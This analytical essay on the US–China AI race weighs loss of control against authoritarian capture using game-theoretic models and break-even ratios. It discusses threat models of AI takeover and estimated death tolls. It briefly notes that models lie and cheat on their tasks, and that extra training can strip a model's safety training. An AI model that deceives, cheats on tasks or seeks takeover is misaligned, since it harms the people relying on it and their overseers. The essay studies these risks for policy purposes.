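Amodei doubts that anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, because the recipe for powerful AI is simple, the rewards are enormous and nobody could enforce an agreement. Aschenbrenner compares AI treaties with nuclear ones. When America and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A treaty that banned nuclear weapons entirely would be less stable, because the first country to break it would have a huge advantage. He thinks a treaty on superintelligence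 would be unstable in the same way, because a country that cheated could gain a huge advantage by getting a few months ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with a simple game between two countries. The table shows how good each outcome is for one country, first as advocates of racing see it and then with two corrections.

| Outcome for one country | Racers' view | Adding the dangers of a race | Also doubting decisive power |
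|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **It races alone** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **It holds back alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the racers' view, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It scores 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race, although both would prefer to hold back together, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. After the two corrections, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

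That is true, but in the last column racing still beats holding back if the rival races, and is no worse if the rival doesn't. A country that takes its rival's behaviour as fixed should therefore race if it sees any chance that the rival will. The case against racing has to rest on the paper's other claim, that each country influences the other. If America races, China may conclude that it must race too.

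The influence would have to be fairly strong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that China races if America does. Using the last column, America's expected payoff from racing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. If America holds back, it gets 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races, so holding back is better only if it cuts the chance of China racing to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, so the 60% is illustrative.

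They also mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the value of "both race" could fall below zero, and holding back could be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to race. But a country that held back alone would still be in danger if its rival lost control of its AI, so the value of holding back alone might need to fall as well.

Critics of racing doubt that China is rushing to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would gladly hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Aschenbrenner prefers to negotiate from strength, waiting until America is clearly going to win and then offering China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for safety rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would wait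 to lose instead of attacking first. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike.

### Whether speed preserves the lead

America's lead has not proved very durable so far. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025, Abiri reports. America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its AI companies attracted nearly 12 times as much private investment in 2024. The gap shrank anyway because researchers change jobs, many developers publish their models, and matching an older model gets cheaper every year. Abiri concludes that countries that give up safety for speed accept permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

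Anthropic argues instead that Chinese developers keep up by evading American chip controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In May 2026 it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought that acting on both problems could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cited an analysis that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

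If Anthropic is right, the lead depends mainly on keeping chips and model outputs away from China, which a government can do without cutting safety tests. Speed also achieves less when copying is easy, because a rival that copies each new model six months later will move faster whenever the leader does. The gap in ability would grow, since more progress would fit into six months, but both countries would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

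Abiri also doubts that safety rules slow companies down much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is plausible for disclosure rules and routine tests, but it can't be true of a pause in training, which delays the company however well the government designs the rule.

### Three positions

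People who disagree about these premises often disagree about the direction in which racing moves each risk. There are three main positions.

| Position | Racing's effect on loss of control | Racing's effect on authoritarian capture |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing lowers both risks** | Less likely | Less likely |
| **Slowing lowers both risks** | More likely | More likely |
| **There is a real trade** | More likely | Less likely |

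Aschenbrenner thinks racing lowers both risks, because a lead buys time for safety. He imagines that developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but is three times as long as a two-month lead. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models without proper tests and to make governments reluctant to regulate. Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, which they can study and use as assistants, so an extra month of safety work may be worth more later than it is now.

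This plan is coherent, and the point about capable models is probably true to some degree. But a lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it to work on safety. American companies also compete with one another, and their government may not want to restrain them. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Amodei, who hopes democracies will use their lead to build AI more carefully, complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest measures because there is so much money to be made. The physicist Max Tegmark objects more fundamentally to this plan, which its supporters call the "entente" strategy. He calls the competition a suicide race because a country that builds AI it can't control loses along with everyone else, however far ahead it is.

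Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think slowing would lower both risks. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because finding that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer is willing to stop. Many safeguards are also political. Even with very good software, legislatures need time to debate, and rivals need time to negotiate agreements that prevent a war.

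On this view, slowing down also makes authoritarian capture less likely, because China would have less reason to race and America would have more time to stop someone at home from using AI to take power. Rendall and colleagues also favour sharing safety research with China. During the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do the same with alignment methods, since it would gain nothing from China losing control of a superintelligence.

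This position depends on China's response, which is its weakness. If China kept racing at full speed, American restraint would do less to prevent a loss of control and could make Chinese dominance more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, but it is the one that most worries supporters of racing.

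Amodei states the third position in his January essay, where he writes that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead. Someone who thinks one option, racing or slowing, lowers both risks should favour it, whether or not they consider a permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction. Only people who hold the third position, that each option lowers one risk and raises the other, also need to weigh how bad each outcome would be.

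Each position could be right about some decisions. Better security for model weights probably lowers both risks. The trade-off between them is likely to be greatest for long delays that bind a whole country, since these could use up its entire lead. The table may also leave out a trade-off. Forethought judged a coup more likely when one project is far ahead of the rest, so a long lead that gives more time for safety could also make authoritarian capture at home more likely.

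### Which risk to call the side effect

Advocates of racing treat authoritarian capture as the target risk, the one their policy is meant to reduce, while their critics usually treat loss of control as the target. This choice doesn't affect the result of a complete calculation, which counts both risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing brings a 10% chance of loss of control and a 5% chance of capture, that slowing brings 6% and 8%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Compared with slowing, racing lowers the chance of capture by 3 percentage points but raises the chance of loss of control by 4, so slowing is better whichever risk is called the target.

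The labels start to matter when people add a burden of proof. Suppose a government adopts a new policy only if it prevents at least twice as much harm as it causes. Racing fails this test because it prevents 3 points of harm and causes 4. Slowing also fails because it causes 3 points and prevents only 4, when it would need to prevent 6. The government therefore keeps whichever policy it took as the baseline.

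Racers tend to take the current pace as their baseline. In January Amodei called "substantially slowing" AI untenable and would accept only a "slight moderation". Against that baseline, each month of testing is a loss that safety advocates have to justify. Racers ask for less evidence of the Chinese threat. Aschenbrenner says America should assume it will face an all-out Chinese effort, although he grants that China might prove incompetent or regulate its own industry heavily. Someone whose first concern is loss of control can reverse the burden of proof by taking the safest pace as the baseline. Racers would then have to prove that China is racing and that greater speed would help.

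Amodei's standard of proof changed within five months. In January he wanted limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger. In June he wrote that the risks had clearly arrived, and proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail safety tests, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Developers would have to submit to the tests before release, so regulators would not have to wait for an accident.

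The choice of target also affects which agency takes charge. Aschenbrenner sees superintelligence as a national security issue and wants AI companies to work with the military and intelligence agencies. Those agencies are used to keeping secrets, and might well classify a new alignment method to stop China from using it. A safety regulator would have more reason to publish the method, because an AI that escaped control in China could also kill Americans.

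An analyst who thinks only about loss of control may overlook the side benefits of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that well-aligned AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so a delay could let patients die whom an earlier cure would have saved. An analyst who thinks only about China may overlook how slowing down could help prevent nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that AI will help countries find one another's hidden nuclear weapons. Slower development would give governments more time to negotiate safeguards.

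### Who bears the risks

Graham and Wiener's classification depends partly on whether the two harms are of the same kind. It makes more sense to treat them as different, because loss of control could kill everyone, while a dictatorship would probably leave most of its subjects alive. That leaves substitution and transformation as the possible types. The harms could count as the same kind if we defined both as people losing the power to govern themselves.

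For Americans, racing mostly substitutes one risk for another, since they would suffer from either Chinese dominance or their own developers losing control. For people in Brazil or Nigeria, it is closer to a risk transformation, in which reducing one group's risk creates a different risk for another group. A global loss of control would harm them as much as Americans, but how much they would gain from an American victory depends on how each superpower would treat them, and they can't vote in either country. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies might give some outsiders a voice, but only if their governments joined.

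Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the argument for racing usually appeals to national self-interest. To justify racing morally, its supporters would have to show that an American victory would be much better for the whole world. They may be right that it would be, but more than nine in ten people live outside the United States, and an American government that races accepts a risk of catastrophe on their behalf without asking them. A government that slows down also imposes a risk on outsiders. If China gained ground as a result, the people of Taiwan, who also cannot vote in American elections, could be among the first to suffer.

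## Comparing loss of human control with permanent authoritarian rule

Anyone who believes that racing makes authoritarian capture less likely but loss of control more likely has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other. A short inequality shows what that decision depends on.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose an AI race can end in only three ways. People lose control of AI, or an authoritarian government or faction captures it, or neither happens. Let L stand for the harm of losing control and C for the harm of capture, each compared with a future in which neither happens. The expected loss from a policy is then

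P(loss of control) × L + P(capture) × C,

where P means probability. Racing raises P(loss of control) and lowers P(capture), so it has the lower expected loss if

fall in P(capture) × C > rise in P(loss of control) × L.

Dividing both sides by L gives

fall in P(capture) × (C ÷ L) > rise in P(loss of control).

The severity ratio, C ÷ L, is how many times worse capture is than loss of control. Racing and slowing are equally bad at the break-even ratio, which is how much racing raises the probability of loss of control divided by how much it lowers the probability of capture. Regulators also calculate break-even values when they cannot quantify one side of a comparison.

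Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Loss of control | Capture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowing** | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| **Racing** | 15% | 12% | 73% |

Racing raises the probability of loss of control by 5 percentage points and lowers the probability of capture by 8, so the break-even ratio is reached when capture is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625 times as bad as loss of control. Someone who thinks capture is half as bad should prefer slowing. If loss of control counts as 100 units of harm and capture as 50, slowing has an expected loss of 10 + 10 = 20 and racing has 15 + 6 = 21. Someone who thinks the outcomes are equally bad should prefer racing, which then has an expected loss of 27, compared with 30 for slowing.

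Only the changes in probability affect the break-even ratio. If loss of control were 50% likely under slowing and 55% likely under racing, the ratio would still be 0.625. A person can therefore be very pessimistic about AI and still favour racing if they think slowing down would hardly reduce the risk.

The ratio is sensitive to errors in those changes, though. If the rise could be anywhere from 2 to 8 points and the fall from 4 to 12, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 0.17 to 2.

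### Counting each outcome once

The calculation works only if the outcomes are mutually exclusive, and it is easy to make them overlap by accident. A dictator could win the race and then lose control of the AI that won it. Suppose this happens in a quarter of the captures in the example. Then 5 of the 20 percentage points of capture risk under slowing, and 3 of the 12 under racing, belong under loss of control. The corrected figures are 15% loss of control and 15% capture for slowing, and 18% and 9% for racing, which gives a break-even ratio of 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. Counting these cases under both outcomes would give 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 and make racing look better than it is.

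People often mix the two harms when they explain why they fear a Chinese victory. In the online thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one commenter attributes roughly two fifths of the badness to a higher risk of misaligned AI taking over, and three fifths to a worse long-term future if no takeover happens. Only the second part should count towards the severity of authoritarian capture, because the first is already included in the probability of losing control. Another commenter has heard the same people switch between these two reasons on different occasions.

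Some outcomes are hard to classify as either loss of control or authoritarian capture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labour and judgement. A country might end up with elections that change nothing and a few rich families who believe they are in charge. A workable rule is to call the outcome capture if a small group of people could still change course, and loss of control if nobody could.

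### Adding domestic capture and war

The 12% chance of capture under racing may cover only foreign dictatorships. If racing also adds 4 points of capture at home, because a crash programme gives very few people control of the best AI, the total chance of capture under racing is 16%. Racing then removes only 4 points compared with slowing, and the break-even ratio doubles to 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. This fairly small domestic risk reverses the decision for someone who thinks capture and loss of control are equally bad, because slowing now has an expected loss of 30, against 31 for racing.

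This assumes that a coup in Washington would be as bad as Chinese dominance. If it were half as bad, the 4 points would count as 2, and the break-even ratio would be 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

War needs a term of its own, for wars that end in neither catastrophe. (A war that ends with a dictator ruling the world belongs under capture.) The break-even ratio becomes

(rise in P(loss of control) + rise in P(war) × W) ÷ fall in P(capture),

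where W is how bad such a war would be compared with loss of control. If racing makes war 2 points more likely and W is 0.2, the war term is 0.4. That raises the ratio from 0.625 to 0.675 in the original example, and from 1.25 to 1.35 with domestic capture included. The war term could also be negative. If American restraint tempted China to attack Taiwan, racing would lower the chance of war, and the break-even ratio would fall.

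### Obedient AI is useful to tyrants

The probabilities of capture and loss of control depend on each other. A would-be dictator needs AI that carries out long plans reliably. A misaligned system endangers everyone, but it is a poor tool for governing because it might abandon the plan halfway or turn on its owner. Better alignment removes this obstacle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, conclude that many current alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, probably make catastrophic misuse more likely.

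Much depends on whom the AI serves. If it pursued the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally, it would have nobody to oppress. But the techniques developers use to align a model can also retrain it to serve someone else. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. Another is representation engineering, which alters the activity inside a model, for instance to make it more or less honest. A small amount of extra training can also remove a model's safety training. A government that coerced a company's engineers, or a thief who copied the weights, could use any of these methods.

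The AI features that protect people from losing control can also be the most useful to a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which an AI shares its developers' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change as theirs do. Dynamic alignment protects better against loss of control because people can correct their mistakes, but it also serves a dictator better because his plans will change. Corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction from outside, has the same drawback. An army of corrigible robots would stop on a president's orders, but it might also obey an order to fire on a crowd.

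Developers could train an AI to resist misuse, and a very capable one might do so well. But customers generally want assistants that follow instructions, and an AI that refuses improper orders might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down.

Better alignment tends to raise the risk of misuse, but not always. Partial alignment might prevent a takeover by AI without making the AI dependable enough to run a dictatorship. It could also leave both risks in place, with AI obedient enough to help someone commit one enormous crime but not safe enough to trust afterwards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about research that makes a model's behaviour stable under attack, and about political measures such as outside testing, which seldom reduce one risk by raising the other.

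An analyst who changes the estimated probability of either loss of control or authoritarian capture has to reconsider the other. Suppose that slowing down gives researchers time to align AI in 5 of every 100 futures where they would otherwise have failed. If a tyrant controls the AI in one of those five, slowing down has moved one percentage point of probability from loss of control to capture.

The difficulty of alignment also affects both risks. If alignment is very hard, China could not control superintelligence either, and so could not use it to rule the world, which means that beating China prevents little capture. If alignment is easy, racing adds little danger of losing control, and most of the remaining danger comes from people. Suppose that racing raises the chance of losing control by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of capture by 1 if alignment is hard, but raises the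 first by 1 and lowers the second by 8 if alignment is easy. The break-even ratios are 5 ÷ 1 = 5 and 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125. Someone who considers both cases equally likely should average the changes before dividing, which gives 3 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.67. Averaging the two ratios instead gives 2.56, which is far too favourable to slowing.

### Extinction, AI rule and lasting autocracy

Loss of control could mean that everyone dies, or that people survive in a world run by AI. Both outcomes need to be compared with permanent authoritarian rule.

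| Outcome | Lives lost | Chance of recovery | Who shapes the long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | Everyone | None | The AI, or nobody |
| **Survival under AI rule** | Anywhere from few to most people | Probably very low | Mostly the AI |
| **Lasting autocracy** | Perhaps 100 million, possibly billions | Low but uncertain | The ruler and any successors |

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people alive would die on average. This average combines a 25% chance of human extinction with a 75% chance that about 35% of people would die. The notes count some fates short of death as deaths, such as an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent.

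Most deaths would result from the AI's industrial expansion or from the takeover itself. An AI that filled the planet with factories might boil the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore spare them. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 70% chance that an AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough to keep people alive. A slight motive would not protect people if killing them made the takeover easier, for instance because the AI was still weak enough for them to pose a threat.

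One reader of these notes gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about humans even a little. The reader argued that a lot would have to go right to train an AI to value humans in a way that survives superintelligence, and that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. In an older debate, *But why would the AI kill us?*, a participant thought the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50% than to 99%. These are all guesses, but the outcome would be far deadlier than any government in history.

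Even so, dictatorships killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and perhaps more than 100 million, in the atrocities listed in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A regime that ruled the whole world could kill more people than any of these did, and no outside power could stop it. It could also kill very few, if AI surveillance made resistance hopeless. So the death toll of a future autocracy is very uncertain, but half of humanity would be an unusually high guess.

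The harm of a dictatorship also depends on how long it lasts. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and life in the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. If they were short-lived by nature, he thinks totalitarianism probably doesn't count as a global catastrophic risk. These examples suggest luck, or at least causes that AI could remove. Hitler was defeated by foreign armies, which a world government would not face. Stalin and Mao had successors with different ideas, but AI systems could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes.

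Even so, an autocracy run by people can split, lose its nerve or produce a reformer. Extinction allows for none of this.

### How bad a Chinese-led future would be

The case for racing usually assumes that an American-led future would be much better than one led by the Chinese Communist Party. A writer who is a citizen of neither country questioned that assumption in the online debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asking what life would be like for a foreigner under either system.

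Participants who preferred America pointed to its courts, free press and voters. These may matter most in the early years of powerful AI, when the government will make mistakes that someone has to notice. An American government that handled mass unemployment badly could lose the next election, a pressure China's leaders don't face. One participant thought America might move quite quickly to a basic income for everyone. Participants also cited the police state in Xinjiang and the repression of Hong Kong as evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party treats people who get in its way.

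Another participant expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally, because American productivity gains have gone largely to the rich while workers' wages stagnated. Someone replied that Xi Jinping has campaigned against inequality but also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that his government has been reluctant to support consumers even in recessions. Both sides have a point, but if AI did nearly all the work, most people would depend on whoever owned it, and neither government's record shows how it would treat a population whose labour it no longer needed.

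The strongest reason to prefer the American system is still Aschenbrenner's point that free societies can correct their errors, especially if the most important moral discoveries are still ahead. But China has changed a great deal too. The party that collectivised farming under Mao later embraced markets, so its present ideology may not last forever. A race could also damage the institutions that make America preferable. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a few executives end up steering the country without a coup. Washington puts all American AI development under one secret council to stay ahead of China. When the president tries to block a merger between the two leading companies, the attempt fails because the council's economic models predict that China would overtake America.

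This affects the severity ratio, because C and L measure losses compared with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose an ideal future is worth 100, a Chinese-led future 40, and loss of control 5. If the alternative is the ideal future, the severity ratio is 60 ÷ 95, or 0.63, just enough to favour racing in the original example. But if the realistic alternative is an American-led future worth 70, the ratio is 30 ÷ 65, or 0.46, which favours slowing. Comparing a realistic Chinese-led future with an idealised American-led one therefore overstates the case for racing.

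American policy also rarely decides which country gets advanced AI. One participant suggested that the choice is often between China getting it 6 to 12 months after America and 3 to 6 months after. Many of these policy choices would change the probability of Chinese dominance only slightly, however bad that dominance would be.

### Whether human takeover is worse than AI takeover

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson tentatively disagrees with most people's assumption that they would rather live under a human dictator than a rogue AI. He first compares an average human with an average AI. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, while developers reward models for being helpful and honest, and can watch them much more closely than any parent watches a child. He therefore expects the average AI to behave better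 by human standards.

But the average human or AI does not seize the world, so Davidson asks what a takeover would reveal about whoever carried it out. An AI takeover would mean that alignment had at least partly failed. Human values are also fairly familiar, while an AI's could be almost anything, so the AIs that seize power might be much worse than the average one. He thinks this concern is real but moderate, because an AI might seize power due to its developers' failure to make it accept correction, despite their success in giving it decent goals.

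A human who took over would probably be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed. Such people can also be vengeful or sadistic, traits Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He adds that a human ruler would be more likely to blunder, though one who took advice from AI could avoid this. However, a dictator with total security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat people than dictators do now.

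Davidson identifies a weakness in his own argument. Future models may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, where a computer scores the results. Such training rewards completing tasks rather than kindness, and an AI trained this way might fill the future with something of no value to people. His description of models as "really nice and ethical" now looks generous given Barak's 2026 account, in which they lie and cheat on their tasks.

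LessWrong readers raised two main objections in reply to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One was that the unintended goals AI systems learn may become harder for people to understand as the systems grow more complex. The other was that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, since hardly any competent human wants everyone dead. The reader who raised the second objection argued that most of what people want beyond food and safety involves other people, even if only to have them cower, and that the world could still improve as long as some humans survive.

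One reply is that no human has ever had enough power to test whether a ruler would keep people alive, since even Hitler needed his followers. A ruler who could replace followers with AI companions, funnier and more loyal than any human, might not bother to keep many people alive. That is possible, but it requires a ruler with unusual preferences, whereas an AI could cause extinction through indifference. The objection about recovery is stronger still, and Davidson's essay does not really answer it.

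Davidson's argument concerns a person who chose to seize the world, so it fits a coup by a company's chief executive fairly well and the Chinese government less well. A state that won an AI race would have thousands of officials with ordinary lives and families, and its leaders would not have been selected for wanting to rule the planet. If Davidson is right about ruthless individuals, domestic capture could be worse than Chinese dominance, and analysts should give it a separate, higher severity ratio.

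### Present people and the long-term future

The severity ratio also depends on whose lives count. Whether an AI takeover kills everyone or nobody matters greatly to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, but it may matter little to someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, because the AI would control that future either way. Redwood Research takes the long-term view when it says that moderate disagreements about the death toll should not change what people do. If the priority is people alive today, those disagreements should affect decisions, because raising the expected toll from 25% to 90% of humanity makes loss of control 3.6 times as deadly.

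The ratios in the table are illustrative. They are based on 8 billion people with 40 years left to live on average. Unless a row gives different figures, loss of control kills half of them and capture kills 100 million. The percentages for the long-term future are invented.

| What counts | Harm of loss of control | Harm of capture | Severity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 4 billion | 100 million | 0.025 |
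| **Deaths, if capture kills a quarter of humanity** | 4 billion | 2 billion | 0.5 |
| **Life-years, with unfree years worth 10% less** | 176 billion | 35.6 billion | 0.20 |
| **Life-years, with unfree years worth 50% less** | 240 billion | 162 billion | 0.68 |
| **Long-term future, mild autocracy** | 95% of its value | 50% of its value | 0.53 |
| **Long-term future, wasteful autocracy and decent AI** | 80% of its value | 95% of its value | 1.19 |

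At the original break-even ratio of 0.625, most of the present-centred views favour slowing. The exception is the view that an unfree year is worth only half as much as a free one. That view makes capture much worse, because nearly everyone would survive it and live the rest of their lives without freedom. Someone who would risk death to escape a dictatorship could reasonably hold it.

Concern for people alive today is also a reason to hurry, because about 60 million people die each year and advanced AI might eventually save many of them. In the example, racing raises the probability of losing control by 5 percentage points, which adds 200 million expected deaths, and prevents 8 million by making capture less likely. Even if AI could end all death the moment it arrived, slowing down would have to delay it by more than three years to result in as many deaths as racing. Realistically, AI would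 save fewer people at first, so a longer delay would be acceptable.

On the long-term view, a permanent dictatorship can be as bad as extinction even if it kills nobody. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" and classes it as an existential risk, because humanity would survive but lose its chance of a good future. 80,000 Hours adds that it might be worse than extinction. If a cruel ruler filled the future with suffering, an empty universe would be better, so capture could destroy more than 100% of the future's value.

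A chance of recovery, by contrast, reduces the expected harm of authoritarian rule. If a mild autocracy has a 30% chance of collapsing early enough for people to regain everything they lost, its expected harm falls from 50% of the future's value to 35%, and the severity ratio falls from 0.53 to 0.37. Someone focused on the long-term future should therefore care more about whether a dictatorship could ever end than about how many people it would kill in its first decade.

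The value of a future run by AI is even harder to judge. If the AI cared about things that people also value, such as friendship or discovery, its civilisation might be worth a good deal even with no humans in it. If it cared only about something like finishing tasks on time, the future might be worth almost nothing. Two people who fear China equally can therefore disagree about racing because one of them expects a future run by AI to be more valuable than the other does.

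## Game models and simulated AI races

The probabilities in the break-even calculation depend partly on how much risk each rival accepts, and each rival decides that by guessing what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can work out how much risk the two would settle on. A game model can show how the danger changes when two sides respond to each other, but it can't show how dangerous AI is in the first place, because the modellers choose that number themselves.

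### How much safety rivals give up

Most later work builds on a model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

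c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, skill mostly decides who wins. If μ is small, cutting corners does.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Compared with winning, the team therefore loses 1 in a disaster and e in a defeat. Enmity is the same as the severity ratio, except that it measures both losses against the team's own victory. At e = 0.25 a disaster is four times as bad as defeat, and at e = 1 the two are equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe people who prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

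Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because it replaces a rival's AI that would have worked just as often. But the team also causes more disasters in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

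s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety falls to 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Neither team gains from this, since both cut corners equally and each still wins half the time. If e were 0.5, both would choose total safety.

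Here, severity affects probability, although the break-even calculation treats them as separate inputs. If both governments decide that the other's dominance would be worse than they had thought, racing becomes more likely to end in loss of control. Someone who doubles their estimate of how bad Chinese dominance would be therefore can't leave the other terms unchanged.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. Suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by a margin, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level at least Δ lower. Its expected payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it loses. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ ÷ e, so the leader can choose that level without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. With a margin of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses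 a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. With the same enmity and a margin of 0.5 or more, it takes no risk.

The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to a race with μ = 2, where skill matters more than in the example above.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
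| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and more teams and more knowledge of capabilities usually make it more dangerous. But extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When skill matters little and enmity is below 1, a race in which teams know each other's capabilities can be safer than one in which each knows only its own.

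Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. That would make sense if disaster were the only danger, but a single merged project could also make a coup more likely, and their model doesn't include that risk. The model also leaves out the option of stopping. Some team always builds the AI, and only the level of care varies.

### When a leader or a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), by three researchers linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race in which the rivals can wait. Two states' knowledge of a technology grows by chance from level 1 to level 3. At level 3 a state can use the technology without risk. At level 2 it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At level 1 it has only one version to deploy, which is dangerous. Winning is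 worth 0, defeat −e and disaster −1, so e again measures how bad defeat is relative to disaster.

Take two states tied at level 2. If both wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of winning and so expects to lose e/2. Let p be the chance that deploying the weaker version now ends the race one way or the other, and d the chance that it ends in disaster. Deploying early is worthwhile if

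p × e > 2 × d.

If the weaker version has a 20% chance of ending the race and a 1% chance of disaster, tied states wait when enmity is 0.1 or lower and deploy before they have to when it is higher.

An unequal race can be safer or more dangerous than a tie. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much hope of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance, it risks using technology it barely understands, and the danger falls once it catches up and has a safer version to use. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a foot race, in which a runner slightly too far back may cut a corner, while runners who are level have no need to cheat and those far behind give up.

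The leader's choice depends on how it expects its rival to behave. A leader that fears a reckless rival may deploy early, partly to win and partly to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. Waiting is less risky if the leader expects the rival to be careful after catching up.

This bears on whether America should try to extend its lead over China. A lead long enough to make China give up would reduce the danger in this model, but a shorter one might leave China desperate instead, and nobody knows how long the lead would need to be.

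Safety research can backfire as well. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard draws level, both use only the weaker version. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would start using a version they had been holding back. Once the risk is below 17%, reducing it further does make a disaster less likely.

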